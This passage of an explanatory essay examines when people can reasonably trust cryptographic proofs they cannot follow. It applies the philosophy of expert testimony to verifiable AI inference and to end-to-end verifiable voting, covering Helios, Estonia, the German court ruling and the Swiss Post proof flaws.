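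The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that people do not always need to collect such evidence first. During a long calculation, a person relies on her memory of earlier results without first testing that memory. Burge held that she is entitled to do so unless she has a reason for doubt, and that people can be entitled in the same way to rely on a computer that carries out a proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, a person can have this kind of entitlement without understanding what makes her belief reasonable.

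Burge once held a related view, that accepting another person's word can give knowledge that does not depend on experience. He later decided this was a large mistake, because the listener has to hear or read the words. The same correction presumably applies to a computer's output, but it makes no difference to the customer, who needs only a reasonable belief. Burge's condition that there be no reason for doubt matters much more to her. Appel and Haken wrote their program and understood what it was doing, whereas she may know only that the app came from Harrow, which earns fees when she follows its advice. That is a reason for doubt, so on Burge's account she cannot simply take the tick at face value.

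### Whether it accepts only true statements

She cannot test the second premise herself, so her grounds for believing it have to come from experts. She can change one word of the reply and watch the verifier reject it, but a forger would look for the rare false statement that the verifier accepts.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something because she has good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. If knowing the paper's result required having all the evidence, no single person would know it. Hardwig leaves open whether a person can know something without having the evidence for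 it or whether only the group knows it. A system such as FlashProve raises the same question, since one specialist may understand the protocol, another the Lean proof and a third the verifier's C++ code.

Hardwig adds that a layperson who insists on thinking for herself about everything will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) starts from nearly the opposite position, that belief requires some personal experience of understanding. The customer could get a little of that experience by working through Freivalds' check on two small matrices and seeing why a random test exposes a wrong answer. But she would not learn from this whether a particular verifier runs its random tests properly. A system with a faulty Fiat–Shamir transform relies on the same idea and would seem just as convincing to her.

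Relying on experts is rational only under certain conditions. A chain of people who rely on each other has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If every reviewer assumes that an earlier one checked the difficult part, their combined opinion is worth very little. Hardwig also accepts that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to experts who have a stake in the outcome, are lying or are covering for colleagues. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he argued that relying on experts means relying on their character, including their honesty about the limits of their competence. Harrow's cryptographers have an obvious stake in the outcome. *Living with Ignorance* points out that such a conflict of interest does not show that experts are deceiving anyone. The customer still has to take the possibility seriously.

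Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to decide which of several rival experts to believe. The table applies them to a proof system.

| Kind of evidence | What the customer might find | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments with each other | The designers answer their critics in public | A skilled debater can be wrong |
| Agreement from other experts | Several teams endorse the system | They may all have relied on one review |
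| Appraisals and credentials | The designers hold university posts | Leading researchers designed Zcash's flawed protocol |
| Interests and biases | Harrow did not pay the reviewers | Experts may hide their connections |
| Track record | The designers' earlier systems have no known forgeries | Successful forgeries look like valid proofs |

Agreement is easy to overrate. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word, because they would have agreed whether or not it was true. Similarly, ten endorsements of a proof system count as one if nine of the reviewers accepted the first review without checking it.

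In many fields, a track record is the evidence a novice can judge best. Someone who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Cryptographers rarely face such a public test, because a successful forgery goes unnoticed. A large, unclaimed reward for forging a proof comes closest to one, although a forger might earn more by keeping quiet.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* challenges Goldman's whole approach, arguing that it will not reliably give a novice a better justified opinion. This is most worrying when experts disagree. Cryptographers agree that sum-check is sound, so the customer can reasonably accept that. But they disagree about how much to worry about the Fiat–Shamir transform, and Hardwig advises suspending belief in such cases where possible.

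### Proofs that nobody reads

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) questioned whether experts themselves have good grounds for trusting a proof. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues listen to the proof, referees read it, and other people restate it, find new proofs and use the result in their own work. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. A formal proof that a program is correct gets none of this attention. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, and predicted that nobody would ever read it.

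They also predicted that no automatic system would ever approve a program complex enough for real use. Claude's machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries are strong evidence against that prediction. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reported a critic's complaint that the paper had overstated its case.

One reply is that a computer can check the proof for people. The *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) argued that a convincing proof of the four-colour theorem needed more computing. It called for a single run of a program, together with a machine-checked proof that an output of "yes" would mean the theorem was true. People would then need to examine only the small proof checker and the exact statement it had checked. The same checker can be used on thousands of proofs, so examining it is worth the effort.

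Some parts of a proof system also get the kind of attention that De Millo and colleagues described. Researchers have taught, generalised and built on the sum-check protocol for more than thirty years. A company's circuit for last month's model has no such history, and perhaps only the engineers who wrote it have read it. The customer therefore has better grounds for trusting the protocol than for trusting the circuit or the code, although she is unlikely to know that they are separate.

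Strong belief in a proof can also do harm. De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people remove a system's safeguards because they are sure it cannot fail. Once Harrow's auditors had proofs, they might stop running statistical tests on its replies and lose one of the few ways to notice a forged proof.

### Whether the statement means what she thinks

Another objection in the 1979 paper has held up better. People have an informal idea of what they want from a program. Somebody has to translate that idea into a formal program, and no formal proof can establish that the translation is right.

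The Microsoft researcher Georges Gonthier faced this problem with the four-colour theorem. In 2000 he and his colleagues formally proved that part of a program for the theorem was correct, but then had to ask whether their specification was the right one. They resolved this by formalising the proof of the whole theorem, which they finished in 2005. This worked because the theorem's statement is simple enough for a child to understand. Nobody has a nearly as clear definition of good savings advice, and Harrow's proofs, though valid, don't show whether its advice is good.

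The customer can do more herself here than with the second premise, because she needs plain language more than mathematics. Suppose the app displays this message: "The model that Harrow registered on 3 March wrote this reply. Nobody has checked whether the advice is good." She can check whether Harrow's advertising promises more than that. She still needs an independent expert to confirm that the message is a fair translation of the formal statement.

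In the 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be to trust people and institutions that deserve it, rather than simply to increase trust. To do that, people need evidence they can assess, and publishing more information does not help those who cannot judge it. FlashProve's 19-megabyte proofs are an extreme case, since hardly anyone can make sense of them even though they are available to everyone.

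In a 2013 talk, O'Neill gave the example of a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, who can see this without knowing anything else about its business. Harrow could similarly promise compensation whenever an independent verifier rejects one of its proofs. This would be good evidence against crude cheating but not against forgery, because a company that could forge proofs would be just as willing to make the promise.

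### Whether cryptography removes the need for trust

In 2008 Bitcoin's inventor, writing as Satoshi Nakamoto, proposed a payment system "based on cryptographic proof instead of trust". *Trust in blockchain-based systems* quotes the phrase in its account of the debate that followed. Supporters often call blockchains trustless, meaning that users don't have to trust anyone.

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, consider the word "trustless" largely misleading. They distinguish trust from confidence. Someone who buys a used car knows the seller might cheat, and trusts the seller by taking that risk. Someone with confidence expects something to work and does not think about alternatives. Blockchains increase confidence, but that confidence is reasonable only if certain people behave well. De Filippi and colleagues name four groups: large businesses such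 as mining pools (which process the transactions) and currency exchanges, the programmers who maintain the code, the currency's holders and users, and regulators. In September 2019, three pools controlled nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power. When a software discrepancy split the network in 2013, the largest pools together decided which branch would survive.

De Filippi and colleagues also point out that even a perfectly transparent system may be too complex for a person to analyse, in which case it can make more sense to trust the people behind it than to study it. De Filippi (2022) observes that many people do not understand the technology and blindly believe that they can use it without trusting anyone.

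A customer who relies on a proof of inference also relies on people, including those who designed the protocol, turned the model into a circuit, wrote the verifier and explained what the proof establishes. But this can still be a large improvement over having to trust Harrow, which may profit from deceiving her, because she can rely mostly on people who gain nothing if Harrow lies.

It also matters how many of these people have to be honest. If twenty independent cryptographers review a protocol, any one of them can protect everybody by finding a flaw and publishing it, even if the other nineteen say nothing. But if only Harrow can inspect the verifier's code, Harrow's dishonesty is enough to defeat the check.

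Flaws in published code can go unnoticed for a long time. De Filippi and colleagues attribute confidence in Bitcoin partly to the millions of people who they say have scrutinised its code. Yet in September 2018 Bitcoin's developers disclosed a flaw that had been in the released software for about a year and could have let miners create extra coins.

### What a customer gains from other people's checks

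A person may trust a claim because she can check it herself, because she knows that other people could expose a lie, or because she understands why it is true. A publicly checkable proof lets her check the claim if she has the proof file and a suitable verifier, but she cannot judge the verifier program itself. The proof does not help her understand why the claim is true, and a zero-knowledge proof is designed to hide the weights and intermediate results that an explanation would use. Most customers will never run an independent verifier, so for them the main benefit is that other people can expose a lie.

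Suppose Harrow's app shows a tick whether or not the proof is valid, and Harrow sends 5 per cent of its million customers replies from a cheaper model, with invalid proofs. If one customer in 10,000 uses an independent verifier, the chance that none of these 100 customers gets a bad reply is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The other 999,900 are therefore fairly well protected without doing anything. As with an auditor's random sample, this works only if Harrow cannot tell in advance who will check. It does little for a customer whom Harrow singles out for one false reply.

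The checkers' verifier programs have to be independent of Harrow and of each other. Suppose each verifier has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that Harrow can exploit. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three verifiers have one is one in 1,000. If all three use the same library, a flaw in it can affect them all, so the chance may still be 10 per cent. Having different programmers write the verifiers helps less than the first calculation suggests, because programmers tend to find the same things difficult. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote versions of the same program. Two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

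Someone must also be motivated to check. Customers benefit from each other's checks, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Rivals, journalists and consumer groups have more to gain from catching Harrow, and rewards such as the $150,000 Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj give independent experts a reason to search for flaws.

A failed check protects other customers only if they hear about it and have reason to believe it. Anyone could make up an invalid proof and accuse Harrow of sending it. Harrow should therefore sign each reply together with its proof, so that anyone can check both that Harrow sent the proof and that it is invalid. But to publish this evidence, the customer would have to reveal her question, which may contain details of her savings. She might prefer to show it only to a regulator, and everyone else would then have to trust the regulator. A missing proof is even harder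 to demonstrate, because she has no file to show. A regulator would have to request the proof from Harrow and publish the result.

### Whether reliability is enough

Suppose all these conditions hold and the tick is almost always right. Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the example of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible. Norman suddenly comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but he seems to have no good reason to believe it.

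A customer who believes every green tick is rather like Norman. If Harrow replaced an honest app with a rigged one, she would believe the ticks just as before. To improve her position, she needs some evidence that the verifier comes from an independent source and that the people who look for failures would publish any they found. She does not need to learn about sum-check. With that evidence, she can be justified in believing the technical claim, for much the same reasons that Hardwig gives for believing physicists.

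But people may be owed more than a justified belief. Jeremy Waldron wrote in 1987 that liberals want a social order that can be explained to each person in terms they understand. Germany's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2009, when it ruled that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election that uses voting machines without specialist knowledge. Yet few passengers think an aircraft manufacturer owes them an explanation of aerodynamics, and Harrow's customer can take her savings elsewhere. The case for understandable reasons is stronger when an institution has power over people who have no real alternative, such as applicants for a state benefit. A rejected applicant usually wants to know why. A proof of inference can show that the committed model rejected her application, but it does not give her a reason she could dispute.

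An institution can sometimes give people a reason they can understand and prove that it acted on that reason. A housing office might publish a points rule and give 500 flats to the applicants with the most points. An applicant can work out her own total, but she cannot see other people's records. A zero-knowledge proof could show that, on the list the office committed to, at least 500 applicants had more points than she did. She would understand why she had missed out, and could argue that the rule was unfair. She would rely on experts to vouch for the proof, and on an auditor to confirm that the list contained only real applicants. If the office used a neural network with billions of weights, it could still prove that the network had produced the ranking, but it would have no comparable rule to show her.

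## What verifiable elections show about proofs the public cannot follow

Elections are the closest real test of whether people can rely on proofs they cannot follow. Since the late 2000s, some organisations and governments have used voting systems that offer every voter a cryptographic check. Each person's vote must stay secret, so some of the evidence has to be hidden, as it does with a secret AI model. There is now a record of how these systems fail, how many people use the checks, and what courts think voters should be able to see for themselves.

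### Three checks on a vote

End-to-end verifiable voting lets people check a vote all the way from the voter's choice to the final count.

1. **Cast as intended.** The voter checks that her device encrypted the choice she made.
2. **Recorded as cast.** She checks that this encrypted vote is in the electronic ballot box.
3. **Counted as recorded.** Anyone can check that the announced total follows from the votes in the box.

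Teaching material from the University of Tartu in Estonia calls the first two individual verifiability and the third universal verifiability.

Helios, a voting website that Ben Adida created in 2008, offers all three. The voter's browser encrypts her choice and displays a short code, which is a hash of the encrypted ballot. She can then cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the browser reveals the random numbers it used, and she can confirm with another program that the ballot contained her choice. She then discards that ballot and makes a new one. The browser has to commit to each ballot before the voter decides whether to challenge it, so a rigged browser cannot alter only the ballots that will go unchallenged.

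Helios publishes the encrypted ballots, so the voter can look for her code in the list. The encryption also lets anyone add up the ballots without opening them. In a simplified version, three people vote 1, 0 and 1 for a candidate and hide their votes by adding the random numbers 40, 71 and 25, which gives 41, 71 and 26. These add up to 138, or 41 modulo 97. The trustees, who know only that the random numbers add up to 39 modulo 97, subtract 39 and announce two votes. Each real ballot comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the hidden number is 0 or 1, since otherwise one voter could cast 50 votes by encrypting 50. The trustees also prove that they decrypted the total correctly.

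Adida pointed out that few people realise what these checks guarantee. A Helios voter who finds her code in the list is in much the same position as Harrow's customer who sees a green tick.

### The German court's rule

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only in electronic memory and printed just the totals. After two voters complained, the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* held that using the machines had been unconstitutional, because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge.

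The court reasoned that Parliament's authority comes from the election, so voters need good grounds for trusting the result, and the state's duty to run elections properly does not give them those grounds. It also said that elections in a republic are the joint concern of all citizens, so citizens share the task of monitoring them. The court was concerned about the scale of possible fraud too, because one change to a program can affect every machine that runs it, while falsifying paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had told the court that a person with brief training could swap a machine's memory chip in under five minutes.

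According to the judgment, official tests, seals and criminal penalties could not make up for the missing check. Publishing the source code would not help much either, because only specialists can evaluate it. An on-screen message confirming that the machine had registered the voter's choice was also not enough. By that standard, a green tick would not be enough, although the constitutional principle applies to elections, not savings apps.

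A printed record that the voter can see before casting her vote would satisfy the rule. The court did not decide whether any other technology could, so it is unclear whether a system like Helios would. Anyone can compare two codes, but only an expert can explain why a match means the vote is safe. The court let the election result stand.

### The case for leaving the checking to experts

Germany's Interior Ministry had argued that the principle went too far if it required everyone to be able to verify every technical detail, and that people can manipulate paper elections too. An observer at a polling station sees only one count and must trust others about the rest. With Helios, one competent observer can check the whole count from home. Supporters of expert checking can therefore argue that it protects the public better, even if most people have to trust the expert.

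Estonia has relied on expert checking since it introduced internet voting in 2005. In the local elections of October 2025, 270,818 of 594,117 votes (about 46 per cent) were cast online, according to *Local elections 2025* on the official election website, Valimised.ee. Unlike Helios, Estonia does not publish the encrypted votes, so the public relies on auditors and observers for the third check. Arne Koitmäe, the head of the electoral office, says the entire process can be checked, according to *Online voting* by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR. Anyone may observe the count and take a training course for observers, so citizens who lack the expertise can acquire some of it.

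ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that public trust in the system was generally high and attributed this to the system's transparency. It also found that political divisions over internet voting persist.

In 2025 the election observer Märt Põder complained that the system did not let him satisfy himself that the results were correct. The Supreme Court of Estonia dismissed the complaint without ruling on that question, because the decision he had challenged concerned only which operating systems the voting software would support. Daily Baltic's *Court blocks mobile voting in Estonia’s 2027 parliamentary elections* (2026) reports that in November 2026, after a challenge by Põder and a campaign group, the court overturned a plan to let people vote by phone, although they can still vote by computer.

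The phone app would have had to come from Google's and Apple's app stores. The court found that the stores might alter it, that independent checks would be limited, and that Estonian law would not govern the state's relationship with the companies. It added that these risks could damage confidence in the election even if nothing went wrong. The court did not go as far as its German counterpart. It objected to safeguards that Estonia could not control, not to cryptography that only experts can follow. A phone app for verifying AI proofs would also reach most people through these two stores.

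Swiss citizens who vote online receive a sheet of secret codes by post. If the code for "yes" is 4821 and the code for "no" is 7305, a voter who chooses "yes" should see 4821 on her screen. A virus that changed her vote would not have the code for "yes". Any voter can do the first two checks by comparing codes, but the third depends on mathematical proofs that experts can check and few voters could follow.

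### Swiss proofs that could be forged

Swiss Post's e-voting system, built by the Spanish company Scytl, was supposed to provide "complete verifiability", according to iTnews' *Crypto defect found in Swiss e-voting system*. Before anyone decrypted the votes, several servers shuffled and re-encrypted them in turn, so that nobody could link a vote to a voter. Each server had to prove that it had not changed any votes. In March 2019, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, showed that a server could change votes and still produce a proof that passed verification.

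The flaw was in the servers' commitments. In simplified form, a server commits to a number m by choosing a random number r and publishing a scrambled version of r + t·m. Nobody is supposed to know t. Suppose t is 5, and the server commits to m = 3 with r = 10, which gives 25. A server that knows t can later claim m was 4 and r was 5, which also gives 25. In the Swiss system, the server itself generated the equivalent of t, so a dishonest operator could learn it.

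*How not to prove your election outcome*, by the same three researchers, describes a second flaw. A mistake in the Fiat–Shamir transform, of a kind that has affected many other proof systems, let a decryption server turn valid votes into nonsense that nobody would count, and its false proof of decryption still passed the check. A longer paper with the same title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, also found failures in the checks for individual voters. They published their forged proofs so that others could run the verifier on them.

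The Swiss case is a warning to anyone relying on proofs about AI. The voting system's proofs were supposed to make it unnecessary to trust the people running the servers, but voters were unknowingly trusting those people until someone found the flaws. The case is also encouraging, because outsiders found the first flaw about a month after Swiss Post invited experts to test the system. The flaws might have gone unfixed if the code had been kept secret.

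The terms of access also mattered. Tech Monitor reported that the researchers made the discovery outside Swiss Post's official reward programme and criticised the programme's restrictions on disclosure. In a talk that October, Lewis (2019) said they had refused to sign non-disclosure agreements and had contacted Swiss Post only as a courtesy. New South Wales in Australia also used Scytl software for online voting, so the researchers' freedom to publish was useful to voters there too. Switzerland stopped online voting later in 2019 and resumed limited trials in 2023 with a reworked system.

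### An election that nobody could count

A sound proof system can also fail because of an ordinary human mistake. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the people who design these systems, used Helios for its own 2025 election. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. After one trustee lost his part, IACR (2025) announced that the result was technically impossible to obtain, cancelled the election and started again.

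For the new vote, the association chose a scheme in which any two of the three trustees can decrypt the result. One way to do this is to hide the key in a straight line. If the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 4x, the trustees each receive one of the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two trustees can draw the line from their points and find the key at x = 0, but one point reveals nothing about the key. The election can now survive one lost key, but two dishonest trustees could read individual votes, which previously would have taken all three.

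Helios did not announce a false result, and anyone could see on its public page that one trustee's part was missing. But voters want a result as well as protection from fraud. Similarly, even an honest AI developer could no longer prove anything about a committed model if it lost the secret random number behind its commitment.

### Whether people use the checks

Early work on end-to-end voting focused on the technology rather than the voter's experience, according to the Center for Civic Design's *Innovation for accessible and secure voting* (2026). In the first comparative trial, *Usability of Voter Verifiable, End-to-end Voting Systems* (2014), Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues asked people to vote with Helios and two similar systems, then check their votes. *From Error to Error*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that participants failed to cast a vote 42 per cent of the time and failed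 to verify one 53 per cent of the time. With Helios, people most often failed to cast a vote because they encrypted their ballot but did not then log in to submit it. A better design could probably prevent that mistake, so the figures are better evidence about those versions of the systems than about what voters can learn to do.

Estonia's check is simpler. Valimised.ee's *Checking of an i-vote* explains that after voting on a computer, a person has half an hour to use a phone app to check whether the vote reached the server and reflects their choice. Nearly 10 per cent of online voters did this in the 2024 European election, the highest share until then, according to *I-voting*, from RIA, the state agency that runs the country's information systems.

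Checks by ten per cent of voters can be enough to expose a large fraud, just as proofs of a random sample of replies can expose a provider that swaps many of them. But the voters who check are not a random sample. An attacker might target people who seem unlikely to check, for example by avoiding the computers of people interested in technology. Voters who find a problem also have to report it, and officials have to believe them.

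Voters can miss errors even when checking requires no knowledge of cryptography. Many American voters use a touchscreen machine that prints a paper ballot for them to read before they scan it. Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), set up a realistic polling place in Michigan for 241 people and rigged the machines to print one error on each ballot. Without a reminder, only 40 per cent of participants looked at the printed ballot, and only 6.6 per cent discovered the error, according to the University of Michigan's *Voters fail mock election, exposing voting machine flaws* (2020). A sign above the scanner telling people to check made little difference.

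Suppose an honest count of 10,000 ballots would give one candidate a lead of 100 votes. Switching 51 votes would reverse the result. If 6.6 per cent of the affected voters noticed, officials would receive about three complaints, and might easily assume the voters had made mistakes.

People are far better at detecting changes to their ballots when someone makes them check. Kortum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, required participants to look for changes, and they made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. The difficulty in Michigan was therefore mostly that people did not habitually check. A study at a real polling place, described in Appel's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand*, supports this. Richard DeMillo, who also co-wrote the 1979 critique of program verification, conducted it with Robert Kadel and Marilyn Marks. Half of the voters did not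 inspect their printed ballots, and the others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds at a ballot with 18 contests.

People have less to do with a green tick than with a printed ballot, because software does the checking and they only have to notice when the tick is missing. The browser padlock, which showed that a connection was encrypted, worked the same way. In a 2007 experiment by Stuart Schechter and colleagues, all 63 bank customers typed in their passwords after the researchers had removed the signs of a secure connection. People also misread the padlock when it was there. In a 2021 Google study, only 11 per cent of participants knew exactly what it meant. Many people took it as a sign that a website was trustworthy, although fraudulent sites can encrypt their connections too. Google replaced the symbol in Chrome in 2023.

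No published experiment appears to have tested how ordinary people understand a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model, or a notice that a chip has attested the software. The nearest evidence may be a 2021 study by Rachel Cummings, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles, which found that common descriptions of differential privacy gave people haphazard and sometimes misleading expectations of what differential privacy protects. A test for AI could follow the Michigan design by giving people a savings adviser, making some of its proofs fail, and counting how many people noticed before acting on the advice. Researchers could also ask whether the tick had wrongly made anyone more confident that the advice was good.

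Until someone does this, it is safest to assume that most people will ignore a missing tick. An app could avoid relying on their attention by refusing to display a reply without a valid proof, but every reply would then arrive later because the proof takes time to generate.

### Recounting a random sample of paper

Other election experts prefer evidence that people can see and touch. They aim for software independence, a term Ronald Rivest and John Wack introduced in 2006. It means that an undetected fault in a voting system's software cannot change the result without leaving evidence. End-to-end cryptography can achieve this, as can paper ballots with a proper audit.

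In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the announced winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result.

One version works like a series of bets. Suppose the announced winner has 60 per cent of the vote in a two-way race, and the risk limit is 5 per cent. An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies the gambler's money by 1.2 (0.6/0.5), and each one for the loser multiplies it by 0.8 (0.4/0.5). The audit stops if the money reaches $20 (1/0.05). A sample of 150 ballots with 90 for the winner is enough, because 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ is about 20.5.

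If the race was really a tie, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the bets are fair. A gambler who makes fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the announced winner really lost, the gambler's odds are even worse. The number of ballots needed depends mainly on how close the race was, and hardly at all on the size of the electorate. The number rises to about 15,000 when the winner has 51 per cent of the vote.

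Few voters could derive the stopping rule, so this method also depends partly on experts. But anyone can watch officials roll dice to choose the ballots, see the marks on the paper and keep a tally. A sceptic who rejects the statistics can ask for a full count, which doesn't rely on them.

The audit works only if the paper ballots correctly record voters' choices. Officials have to guard the ballots, and Bernhard and colleagues point out that no audit can detect a machine that printed the wrong choice. Appel therefore argues that voters should mark their ballots by hand.

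Evidence that people can follow does not persuade everyone either. *No Simple Answers* (2022), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, describes how Donald Trump and allies tried to overturn the 2020 result in Georgia, which had replaced its paperless machines with ones that print ballots. Officials counted about five million ballots by hand and confirmed that Joe Biden had won, but the attempts continued.

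### Why AI has no paper ballots

A voter knows how she voted, so she can recognise a false record of her own vote. Harrow's customer doesn't know what the committed model would have written, so she can't tell from reading a reply whether it is genuine. Losing candidates also have a strong reason to look for errors in an election, and they usually have the right to send observers. Nobody has a comparable stake in most replies from an AI model.

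People also cannot recount a model's calculation by hand. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 1,700 years to check a single token from a model with 27 billion weights, so any practical recount needs a computer. The closest equivalent to software independence is for unrelated organisations to repeat the calculation with different programs on different chips, and they need the weights to do that.

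Training data are closer to paper ballots because people can read them. Harrow could commit to its dataset and let the public watch a lottery machine choose 300 documents for volunteers to read. If at least 1 per cent of the documents were articles praising Harrow's funds, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be at most about 5 per cent. Harrow would have to be willing to show the documents. In a dataset of a billion documents, nearly ten million such articles could still go unnoticed. The volunteers would also need a proof of training to know that the model had learned from that dataset and no other, and they would have to rely on experts to judge whether the proof was sound.
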